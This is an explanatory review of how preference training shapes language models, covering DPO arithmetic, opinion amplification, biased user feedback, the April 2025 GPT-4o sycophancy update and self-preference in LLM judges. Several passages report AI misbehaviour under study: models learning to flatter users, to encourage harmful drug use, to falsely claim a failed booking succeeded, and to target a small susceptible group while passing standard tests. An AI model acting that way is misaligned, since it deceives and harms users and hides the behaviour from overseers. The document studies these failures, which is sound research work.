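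Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward that best fits these labels gives A a lead of ln(0.7/0.3) = ln(7/3), or 0.85 points. The ideal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A by e^(0.85/β), which equals (7/3)^(1/β). If the reference model gives each answer half the time,

share of A = 7^(1/β) / (7^(1/β) + 3^(1/β)).

With β = 1, A's share is 70%, the same as among the raters. With β = 0.1, the odds are (7/3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1, and A's share is 99.98%. The table also includes reference models that already favour one side.

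| Share of A in the reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37% | 58% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |
| 80% | 90% | 96% | over 99.99% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1 in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. Training therefore typically raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. At β = 0.01, even a 51:49 split becomes 98:2. The same arithmetic applies to minor choices, such as which of two synonyms to use. In their examples, a model trained with DPO kept giving the doctor in a short story the same name.

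Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which minority preferences almost disappear. They attribute it more to the reference model. Even with a perfect reward model and β = 1, the policy reproduces the raters' split only if the reference model gives both answers equally often. If the reference model gives answer A 1% of the time, the trained policy gives it 2.3% of the time, although 70% of raters prefer it, so collapse can also favour the minority's answer.

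No single value of β solves this for every prompt. A reference model that gives A 20% of the time needs β = 0.38 to reach 70%, and one that starts at 50% needs β = 1. If the reference model gives A 80% of the time, no value of β brings it down to 70%, because the reward favours A.

### A penalty that preserves the split

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, the average of −log π(y), which is larger when the policy spreads its probability over more answers. Training then maximises

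average reward + entropy = log Σ e^r − KL(π ‖ π_match), where π_match(y) = e^(r(y)) / Σ e^r.

As with the KL penalty, only the last term depends on the policy, so the best policy is π_match. In the example, it gives A and B in the ratio 7:3. Xiao and colleagues also consider all penalties that depend only on the prompt, the answer and the answer's probability. They prove that this penalty is the only one that always makes the best policy match the preferences in the reward, apart from extra terms that don't change the result.

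Without a reference model, the bonus can lead the policy to produce meaningless text. Almost all possible strings of words are meaningless, and only the reward model, which never learned to score such strings, is left to steer the policy away from them. When the researchers trained OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, in this way, its perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard training. They then applied the bonus only to answers to which the reference model gave a reasonably high probability, and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

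To test this version, they compared how the policy and the reward model would divide probability between two sampled answers. The average divergence, which is zero for a perfect match, fell by 29% for Llama-2-7B (from 2.23 to 1.57) and by 41% for OPT-1.3B (from 1.16 to 0.68), but both were still far from a match. The Llama model's average output also grew from 108 to 254 tokens (words or word fragments).

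This measure compares exact texts rather than the opinions they express. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long answer is usually far less probable than a short one that expresses the same view. Xiao and colleagues found that their reference models nearly always gave one of two sampled answers a much higher probability than the other, and they suspect that length is a cause. These gaps are therefore weak evidence that the models strongly favoured one side of any debate.

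The matching policy also depends on how many wordings each view has. If A's view has two equally good wordings and B's has one, the three texts get probabilities in the ratio 7:7:3, so the majority view gets 82% of the probability. With ten wordings of A's view, it gets 96%. A reference model prevents this because it divides a view's probability among its wordings.

Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but split the KL penalty into two terms, weighting entropy by α and closeness to the reference model by β. The ideal policy is then proportional to π_ref^(β/α) × e^(r/α), and ordinary training is the special case α = β. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, a reference model that gives A 20% of the time becomes a policy that gives it 67% of the time, close to the target. But in their experiments, values of α between β and 1 gave the best results, because the quality of the text fell as α approached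 1.

### Should a model match the split?

Slocum and colleagues suggest that quality drops partly because much disagreement between raters is random error. If everyone would prefer A on reflection and 30% clicked the wrong button, a model that gives A 99.98% of the time is better than one that reproduces the mistakes. Xiao and colleagues accept a version of this point, since they ask for matching only on prompts with no single correct answer.

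Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, offer some evidence that disagreement can be more than error. In a study set in Malaysia, three participants judged which answers to each prompt were acceptable. On 79% of the 107 prompts, more than one answer had majority support, so keeping only the winning answer would have discarded others that most of the judges accepted. The study had only 20 participants, and an answer needed the support of only two for a majority.

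Even when the disagreement is genuine, a model that matches the split gives fewer people the answer they want than one that always gives the majority's answer. Suppose users are divided 70:30, like the raters, and the model can't tell them apart. Always giving A satisfies 70% of them, while matching the split satisfies 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Matching therefore needs some other justification, such as showing users the range of opinion or not disappointing the same minority every time.

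Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, start from a rival standard from voting theory, under which the model should always give the answer that beats every other in a majority vote, if there is one. In the example, A's share should then be 100%. They study training methods in which two policies compete to produce the answer that raters prefer. These methods can meet the majority standard, and they mix several answers when no answer beats all the others. But Shi and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions, no such contest can guarantee an exact match with the raters' proportions. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes a method that can be adjusted between proportional representation and the majority winner.

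Another option is to stop looking for one policy that suits everyone. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that the same person can be in the minority on formality, level of detail and style at once. If each split is 70:30 and the three are independent, only 34% of people are in the majority on all three. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) reports that a single averaged objective served minority groups worse in a controlled experiment. The experiment used artificial preference data and fixed groups, so the size of the effect in real datasets remains unknown.

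### Training on known mixtures of opinion

To test how closely real training follows a mixture, Liu and colleagues used OpinionQA, a collection of survey questions that the Pew Research Center put to Americans. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people with at most a high school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each comparison, they kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. This left 200 questions for the party comparison, 156 for education and 104 for religion. They set aside half of each set for testing and expanded each remaining question into 25 rewordings for training.

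For each comparison, the researchers made 11 versions of the training data, varying the share of examples that favoured group 1's answer from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. In SFT, this was the share of examples with group 1's answer as the target. In DPO, every pair contained both groups' answers, and the share was how often group 1's was the chosen one. In GRPO, they picked one group's answer at random, with the share as the probability of picking group 1's, and scored eight sampled answers against it.

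Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B were trained along five paths. Every path began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which taught the models to reply with an option number. Earlier stages used balanced data, so only the last stage introduced an imbalance, except in a separate experiment on reversing a model's leaning.

The table gives amplification scores, which measure how far the model's agreement with a group exceeded that group's share of the data. The scores are in percentage points, averaged over the three models, the three comparisons and the eight unbalanced mixtures from 10% to 90%. The highest possible average is +25, and a model that ignored the data and agreed with each group half the time would score −25.

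| Training path | Questions covered in training | Lowest and highest of the nine results | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | +13.2, +17.3 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | +13.6, +18.0 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | +1.1, +15.2 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | +0.2, +8.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −5.7, +17.6 | −8.8 |

On average, every training path amplified the imbalance on the questions covered in training. For example, Llama's agreement with Democrats was 72% after SFT on data with 60% Democratic answers. The effect persisted when the researchers added five times as many general-knowledge examples as opinion examples, and when they started from models that already followed instructions.

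On new questions, the models shifted in the same direction as the data, but by less than the data would imply. Most of the change came as the mixture went from 30% to 70%, and more extreme mixtures added little. Some of this may be because the models learned to prefer high or low option numbers.

### Weaker amplification with GRPO and with reasoning

The small scores for paths ending in GRPO are surprising because Liu and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero for that step. Without the penalty, the policy that maximises average reward would always give the majority answer and score +25.

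Their explanation is that GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of sampled answers. A model that picks one option 95% of the time will pick it in all eight samples about two times in three, and GRPO can learn almost nothing from such a group about which option to prefer. DPO tends to make models confident, so GRPO learns little when it follows DPO. DPO doesn't need varied samples because its pairs already contain both answers. This difference would explain why the order of the two methods matters.

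If this is right, the low score for the path through DPO and then GRPO does not show that the model learned the proportions well. The model began the last stage close to evenly divided, and a training signal that fades early would leave it partway between an even split and full dominance by the majority. It would then be partly luck if the model stopped near the proportion in the data. The same path also had the lowest score on new questions.

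Amplification also mostly disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The SFT and DPO examples for this test included a short justification, written by GPT-5.4, for whichever answer the example favoured. Agreement rose roughly in line with the mixture, but fell below it on the two paths ending in DPO. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models were already so confident before DPO that it could do little to concentrate their answers further.

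That explanation covers only the paths ending in DPO. Another possibility, which the study didn't test, is that the first few words of the reasoning commit the model to one side, and the side varies from question to question. The final answers would then resemble random draws from the mixture, even though the model was confident in each one.

### Why plain imitation also amplified

The SFT result is unexpected because the SFT loss is lowest when the model reproduces the proportions in its data. The scoring probably explains the result, since it recorded only each model's most probable option. The effect of the scoring depends on how the researchers assigned the two groups' answers to the 25 rewordings of each question, but they report only each group's overall share of the answers.

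If all 25 rewordings of a question had the same group's answer, 60% of the questions in a 60:40 mixture would teach group 1's answer, and a perfect imitator would score exactly 60%, with no amplification. If each rewording instead got its answer at random, a typical question would have 15 examples with one answer and 10 with the other, and group 1's answer would be the more common one on 85% of the questions. A perfect imitator would give both answers in the right proportions, but its most probable option would agree with group 1 on that 85%. Its average amplification score over the eight mixtures would be +20.7, more than the +15.4 that SFT produced.

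Liu and colleagues' confidence measurements suggest that models trained on balanced data learn a mix of answers to each question. Their measure is 1 when a model puts all its probability on one option and 0 when it spreads the probability evenly over all options. After SFT, it was close to 1 when all the data came from one group, but below 0.25 when the data were balanced. Models that had memorised one consistent answer per question should have been confident in both cases. When the researchers scored the full probability distributions, the amplification score also fell most for SFT. It stayed positive, but this can happen even when a model imitates its training data perfectly.

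Most of the amplification after SFT therefore probably comes from always taking the model's top answer. Many applications do this to get repeatable results, so the amplification still affects them. Sampling answers at the model's own probabilities should give something closer to the original mixture. After DPO on balanced data, by contrast, confidence was about 0.7, so the models had concentrated their probability far more than after SFT.

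### Undoing a learned preference

To test whether a leaning could be reversed, the researchers trained 11 versions of each model on answers to the party questions, ranging from fully Republican to fully Democratic, and then trained each version further on each of the 11 mixtures. This second round of SFT could always remove the original leaning. Every version reached an even balance when the new data were between 40% and 60% Democratic.

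DPO on balanced data left the models near where they started. The formula for the ideal policy predicts this, because evenly split labels give both answers the same reward, which makes the ideal policy equal to the reference model. A Llama model that SFT had made fully Republican stayed on the Republican side after DPO on data that were 60% Democratic, came close to balance at 70%, and moved to the Democratic side at 80%. These results are close to what the formula predicts. With β = 0.1, a model that initially gives the Democratic answer one time in a thousand needs labels that are 67% Democratic to give both answers equally often.

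GRPO sometimes could not restore balance. The fully Republican Llama model stayed Republican even when the reward always favoured the Democratic answer. GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model produces, and if the chance of a Democratic answer is 1%, about 92% of groups of eight samples will contain none. When DPO came before GRPO, no final mixture restored balance for 4 of the 11 Llama versions, 5 of the Qwen versions and 8 of the OLMo versions. When GRPO came first, the numbers were 3, 7 and 0.

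Models with similar scores could also differ in how easily their current leaning could be reversed. In one test on Llama, the researchers halved the change that the last training stage had made to the model's parameters. Among models trained in two stages, this flipped 59% of Democratic answers to Republican ones if the model had been Republican after the first stage, compared with 1% if it had been Democratic throughout. The pattern was different when a prompt told the models to ignore the question and give the Republican answer. This flipped 39% of Democratic answers in models that had been neutral after the first stage, but only 2% in models that had been Republican then.

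A developer who starts with a model that already favours one side can't assume that balanced preference data will correct it. Balanced SFT examples are more reliable, at least for the opinions they cover.

### Transfer through unrelated data

Developers often train a small model, the student, on the answers of a larger one, the teacher. This is called distillation. Liu and colleagues tested whether political and religious leanings would pass from teacher to student when the answers had nothing to do with opinions. For each comparison and training path, they chose two Llama-3.1-8B teachers with opposite leanings. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from each of three standard tests, which covered word reference, general knowledge and school mathematics. They then trained three smaller models on the answers and measured the gap in agreement between students of opposite teachers.

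| Model | Gap on covered questions | Gap on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers (Llama-3.1-8B) | 62.8 | 29.2 |
| Student: Llama-3.2-3B | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Student: Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Student: OLMo-2-1B | 5.6 | 3.8 |

The gaps are in percentage points. On covered questions, the students picked up between 2% and 9% of the difference between their teachers. The average was positive for every student, comparison, training path and source of questions, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. The Qwen result is less certain because it is small and the study gives only averages for the students.

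Answering habits could account for part of the transfer. On the word-reference test, which had numbered options, teachers answered "1" to between 13% and 95% of the questions, and two opposite teachers could differ by 65 points. A student that copied such a habit would seem to change its opinions on a survey with numbered options. But the gap also appeared with the general-knowledge test, which used letters, and the mathematics test, which had no options, so option numbers can't explain all of it.

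Cloud, Le and colleagues studied hidden transfer earlier, in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They found that a student model trained on number sequences from a teacher that preferred owls came to prefer owls too, but only when both models had the same starting point. Liu and colleagues found their largest gap on covered questions in OLMo, which comes from a different family than its Llama teachers, so their experiment may involve some other mechanism.

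## How feedback from users skews deployed models

Hired raters and judge models compare answers before a model's release. After release, users also give feedback when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, add a heart, ask for another answer, or keep talking. Developers value this feedback because it is free and plentiful and comes from the people the product is for, but it has its own biases.

A user who clicks thumbs-up has usually seen only one answer, so there is no preference pair. Developers instead train a reward model to predict how likely an answer is to get that reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much accuracy is lost by training on single answers instead of pairs. They kept one random answer from each pair in a public Anthropic dataset, labelled it good or bad, and trained a reward model on those labels. Its accuracy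 on new pairs was only about 3% lower than that of a model trained on the full pairs. But because the answers were chosen at random, the test excluded a major problem with real feedback, where users decide when to react.

### Who reacts, and to what

Users of Meta's AI assistant gave a heart to about 0.1% of messages, according to Han and colleagues. Such sparse feedback can skew training if satisfied users react to some kinds of answer more often than others. Suppose 70% of users are satisfied with an answer that corrects them and 60% with one that flatters them, but one in 1,000 satisfied users gives a heart to the correction and three in 1,000 give one to the flattery. The correction then gets a heart 0.07% of the time and the flattery 0.18%, although fewer users liked the flattery. The difference in log-odds is 0.95. With that difference as the reward and β = 1, a model that flattered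 users 20% of the time before training would flatter them 39% of the time afterwards.

Positive feedback in chat logs also comes disproportionately from some kinds of request. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that prompts that led to praise in two public collections of conversations, LMSYS and WildChat, were slightly more toxic than random prompts. Users also tended to praise models for not refusing improper requests. This evidence is rough, because a language model identified the feedback and agreed with human labels on only 55% of turns in fully annotated conversations. *WildReward* (2026) found that 17% of follow-up messages in WildChat contained negative feedback and 82% contained none. Some users complained about correct refusals. But refusals made up under 3% of the answers Liu, Zhang and Choi sampled, so they explain little of the feedback overall.

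Users also rate conversations in which they have a stake. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones and had more trust in the sycophantic model's competence and integrity. These results fit Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about raters who wrote the prompt themselves, but the experiments didn't test it.

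The timing of users' reactions also skews feedback. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) found that Meta's users often ignored a useful clarifying question and gave a thumbs-up to the final answer, so a model trained to predict thumbs-ups favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to react at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common. Users whom a model serves badly may leave and stop rating it, a feedback loop that researchers have simulated.

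### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on a weighted combination of reward signals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

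A small change in the weights of the reward signals can turn a model that usually corrects users into one that usually agrees with them. Suppose the primary signal scores corrections one point above agreement, and the signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores agreement two points above corrections. If the thumbs signal has 30% of the weight, corrections lead by 0.1 points (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2). If it has 40%, agreement leads by 0.2 points. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1 and a reference model that agrees 20% of the time, the optimal policy agrees 8% of the time in the first case and 65% in the second. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its weights.

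OpenAI's tests missed the model's sycophancy. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and so did a small A/B test, in which some users got the new model and others the old one. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs ratings, so the same skewed feedback influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no evaluation required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

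The rollout ended on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In its second, from 2 May, it announced that it would test for sycophancy before deployment, let behavioural problems block a launch even if the A/B results looked good, and give more weight to hands-on testing.

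Both accounts come from the company itself, which called its explanation an early assessment. It did not report a training run without the thumbs signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the change came from that signal.

### How users rate later models

Ratings of Anthropic's Claude show a similar conflict between approval and users' interests. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a model to classify more than 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 by their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Claude could do this, for instance, by confirming a persecution story or scripting messages to a partner. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of these distortions got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average.

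Ratings were also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. They were well below average when users showed signs of having made judgements or taken actions that were not their own, often because those users expressed regret. Users can therefore penalise a harm they notice, but someone who has come to believe a falsehood may not notice it. The data don't show how the same users would have rated a different answer, and each rating applies to a whole conversation.

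The share of flagged conversations rose during the year but stayed below 10%. The rise may reflect a change in who leaves ratings rather than a decline in Claude's performance. For example, if a model makes fewer plain errors, users will file fewer complaints about them, and every other kind of conversation will make up a larger share of the feedback.

A preference model can also be less skewed than users' ratings. Sharma, McCain and colleagues sampled 32 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. They then applied best-of-N selection with a preference model that Anthropic had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. This neither reduced the rate of disempowering answers nor raised it substantially.

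### Training on real reactions

In the clearest experiment on real users, Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three were trained with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but with different weights on a reward model that predicted heart reactions. They randomly assigned users of Meta's assistant to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

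| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness scores come from a reward model, the safety figures from a set of test prompts, and the counts of hearts and goodbyes from the live test. The models trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. The model trained with the largest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye in every turn, even when the user had typed only gibberish.

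In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. With log-odds as the reward, these messages score about 0.7 points higher than average, which is enough to double their odds at β = 1 and quadruple them at β = 0.5. The observed rate nearly quadrupled, so training amplified the association. Per 100,000 messages, hearts rose from about 100 to 128, while messages with "bye" rose from 720 to 2,800. The margin of error for the increase in hearts runs from about 19% to 37%, but the true uncertainty is larger because the calculation treats messages from the same user as independent.

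The reward model predicted users' reactions well. Across ten earlier models, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts. But it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so this accuracy was no evidence that it could judge quality.

Nie and colleagues describe a longer process, in which Meta trained 15 successive versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. The researchers decided against rewarding the model directly for predicted user reactions during reinforcement learning, partly because the ratio of positive to negative reactions varied between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model could therefore score the type of conversation instead of the reply. The researchers did predict whether users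 would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, but they used these predictions only to help select examples for supervised fine-tuning.

Even a reward model trained on annotators' preferences went wrong once, with version 12. It scored that version above its predecessor 70.7% of the time on user traffic, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations from internal testing. In the A/B test, use per active user fell by 2.9%. Emoji use had also risen sharply. The developers then kept later versions' win rates below 65% and changed the annotation guidelines and data, and emoji use came down again. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement, but these results can't show whether a skew would build up without correction, because the developers intervened between versions.

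The deployed model's old messages can also affect the next model. In one test, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the model was copying the style of earlier turns in the training prompts. Another possible cause is that the reward model gave higher scores to cheerful text, which tends to include emojis.

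### Simulated users and a susceptible minority

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users to study serious harms. Language models played the users and gave ratings, and the researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on these ratings. In one setting, some users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug use. In another, the model had to book a trip with a tool that failed, and users could not see the failure. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage the drug use and to falsely tell users that the booking had succeeded.

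The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated therapy users susceptible, and the other 98% rewarded sound advice. The model learned to recognise the susceptible users from details in the conversation and gave harmful encouragement almost only to them. It did so even when their descriptions did not call them gullible.

The formula for the ideal policy shows why a small minority of users can matter. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and a harmful answer scores one point above a sound one with them and one point below it with everyone else. If the model can't distinguish the two groups, the average gap is −0.96 (0.02 × 1 − 0.98 × 1), and training makes harmful answers rarer. If it can, each group has its own reward gap, and the share of susceptible users no longer affects the ideal policy, though it still affects how much data the model has to learn from. Williams and colleagues point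 out that hired raters are usually harder to target because the model has no information about them.

Such behaviour is also hard to find by sampling. If 2% of conversations contain it, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of missing it. The trained models scored about the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking model stopped lying but began talking users out of their trips.

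The simulations show what training can do if users give such ratings, but not how many real users would give them. Han and colleagues later found the largest increases in hearts in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. That fits the concern about emotional conversations, but they compared types of conversation rather than types of people. In deployment, they found evidence of premature goodbyes and lower helpfulness, which are far milder than the targeted harm in the simulations.

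### Do users and models reinforce each other?

A model shaped by users' preferences may also shape what users believe, and the next model may then learn from those users. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop can lead a population to settle on a false belief and hold it with great confidence.

In their mathematical model, each user repeatedly measures an unknown quantity with some random error and also consults a chatbot. The chatbot forms its own belief partly from the users' beliefs. Users treat it as an independent source, so when it repeats their earlier opinions to them, they count those opinions as new evidence. With N − 1 users, a weight λ₁ that the chatbot gives each user's belief and a weight λ₂ that each user gives the chatbot's, one trip around the loop multiplies the confidence behind an old opinion by

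(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

With 100 users and both weights at 0.09, the product of the number of users and the two weights is 0.81. Old opinions fade as new measurements accumulate, and everyone approaches the truth. With both weights at 0.11, the product is 1.21, so the weight of old opinions grows exponentially and overwhelms new measurements, and the group becomes certain of a wrong value.

The theorem does not establish how wrong that value is. Independent errors partly cancel when many users contribute, so the group could settle very close to the truth. A large error would be more likely if users shared a bias, which the model leaves out. Qiu and colleagues also note that people may trust a source less as the group behind it grows, so a large number of users does not guarantee lock-in.

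Researchers illustrated the feedback loop with a simulation in which 100 people consulted an authority about four topics from a Reddit debating forum. GPT-4.1-Nano played all the roles. Opinions converged towards one end of the range on every topic. The authority's prompt contained everyone's opinions and the researchers trained no model, so the simulation tested the loop's logic rather than preference training.

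Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, which holds about 838,000 conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. They measured the diversity of concepts in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Over the year, diversity fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. They also analysed the most active 1% of users, controlling for time, language and other factors. In all six variants of that analysis, version changes were associated with lower diversity, but the result was statistically significant in only two, and not in the main one (p = 0.07).

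A sudden bend in the trend is some evidence that the new version caused it, since most outside influences change gradually. But a new version differs from the old one in many ways, including its abilities and style, and any of these could change what people ask about, so the bend alone can't show that training on users' earlier messages was responsible. Topics are also an imperfect measure of beliefs, since someone can ask about fewer subjects without changing their mind on any of them. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they don't know why diversity dropped. They suggest randomised experiments, which companies with their own chatbots are best placed to run.

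## What happens when a model judges its own answers

In self-rewarding training, one model writes the answers and also judges which are better. One worry is self-preference, a judge model's tendency to rate its own answers higher than their quality warrants. The definition accounts for quality because a strong model's answers often are better. If a judge picks its own answer in 70% of comparisons, and that answer is better in 65%, the bias is only 5 percentage points.

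### Bias or deserved confidence

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used questions with known answers in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Eleven judges each compared their own answers with those of the same seven models, seeing each pair in both orders. On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct, the largest Qwen and Llama judges were right about 95–97% of the time when they chose their own answer.

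A judge that is usually right when it picks its own answer may still be biased. If a model's answers are correct in 95% of the pairs where only one answer is correct, it will be right 95% of the time even if it always picks its own. Pairs in which the judge's own answer is wrong and the other is right are more informative. In those pairs, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time in general knowledge.

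Even these errors may have little to do with authorship. A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise a correct solution, whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Self-preference is then the difference

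(probability of choosing its own wrong answer) − (probability of choosing another model's wrong answer).

On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54.1% and other models' wrong answers 34.1%. Subtracting the second figure from the first leaves 20 points of self-preference. For Llama-3.1-8B on general knowledge, the same subtraction reduced 35.5% to 0.3%. Across 37,448 comparisons that reproduced four earlier studies, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after this control, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The control is imperfect because two wrong answers can be wrong to different degrees, and the Qwen mathematics figure comes from only 20 problems.

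Training on a label that rewards a wrong answer does the same damage whether the judge favoured its own work or couldn't tell which answer was right. The cause does affect the remedy, because hiding which model wrote each answer can't help a judge that is unable to assess them.

Estimates also disagree about whether larger models judge their own answers more fairly. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the win rate a judge gave its own answers with the win rate three outside models gave them. The judge's figure was 21.6 percentage points higher for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.4 points higher for the 70B version. This is compatible with the 86% figure for Qwen, because larger models make fewer mistakes and so have fewer wrong answers to favour. The outside models are only a rough standard, since they agreed with human raters on 74 of 100 test pairs.

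Some newer models favour other models' answers over their own. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models judge pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated as almost equally good. They measured how often each judge chose its own answer whichever order the two appeared in, then subtracted the rate at which it chose an arbitrarily designated answer when other models had written both. The result ranged from +30.7 points for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −22.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Eight models significantly favoured themselves and nine significantly favoured others.

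Yang and colleagues intend the subtraction to remove general tastes in style, but it can't do so fully. A judge that likes long answers would still seem to favour itself if it writes longer answers than its competitors, and to favour others if it writes shorter ones.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a medical study from November 2026, compares each judge's ranking of its own answer with outside judges' rankings of the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced this bias by about 8%, although one would expect it to increase. Judges also favoured answers from their own model family about as much as they favoured their own. Both results fit the explanation that models in a family share preferences better than the explanation that a judge recognises and promotes its own work.

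### Judges that favour their students

If taste is the cause, a judge should also favour other models that have learned to write as it does. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed in *Preference Leakage* that judges do. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the fine-tuned models against each other.

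The leakage score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own student, a model trained on its answers, exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%. GPT-4o's rate is 10 points higher, which is an excess of 20% relative to the average. The score is the mean of this excess over both students. For Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini, it was 23.6%. The table shows how the score changed when the judge was more distantly related to the model that wrote the training answers.

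| Judge's relation to the writer of the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had itself been trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the second row, the judge's preferences passed through two generations of students with little loss. The judges could not reliably identify their students' answers, but a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82.4% of the time. In a repeat of the test, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their characteristic style.

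The score compares judges with each other, so it doesn't show which judge rates the students correctly. It was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama, perhaps because they have similar preferences. When the large models only labelled pairs for DPO and didn't write the answers, the score was 5.2%. A judge's preferences can therefore pass to a student through labels alone, though imitation passed on far more of them in this test.

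### Ten refinements without training

A model's errors in judging its own output can accumulate even when the model isn't being trained. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had six models translate, write sentences and solve mathematics problems, then criticise their own output and revise it up to ten times. The pipeline kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. The researchers define self-bias as the model's score for its output minus the output's true quality, averaged over examples.

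A graduate student marked errors in 50 translations from Yoruba per model, before the first revision and after the tenth, and scored them on a scale from −25 to 0. The translations had not measurably improved, but GPT-4's self-bias had risen from 8.1 to 14.6 points and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6. When the models had to write a text containing about 30 given words, quality did improve, but their estimates of it rose faster.

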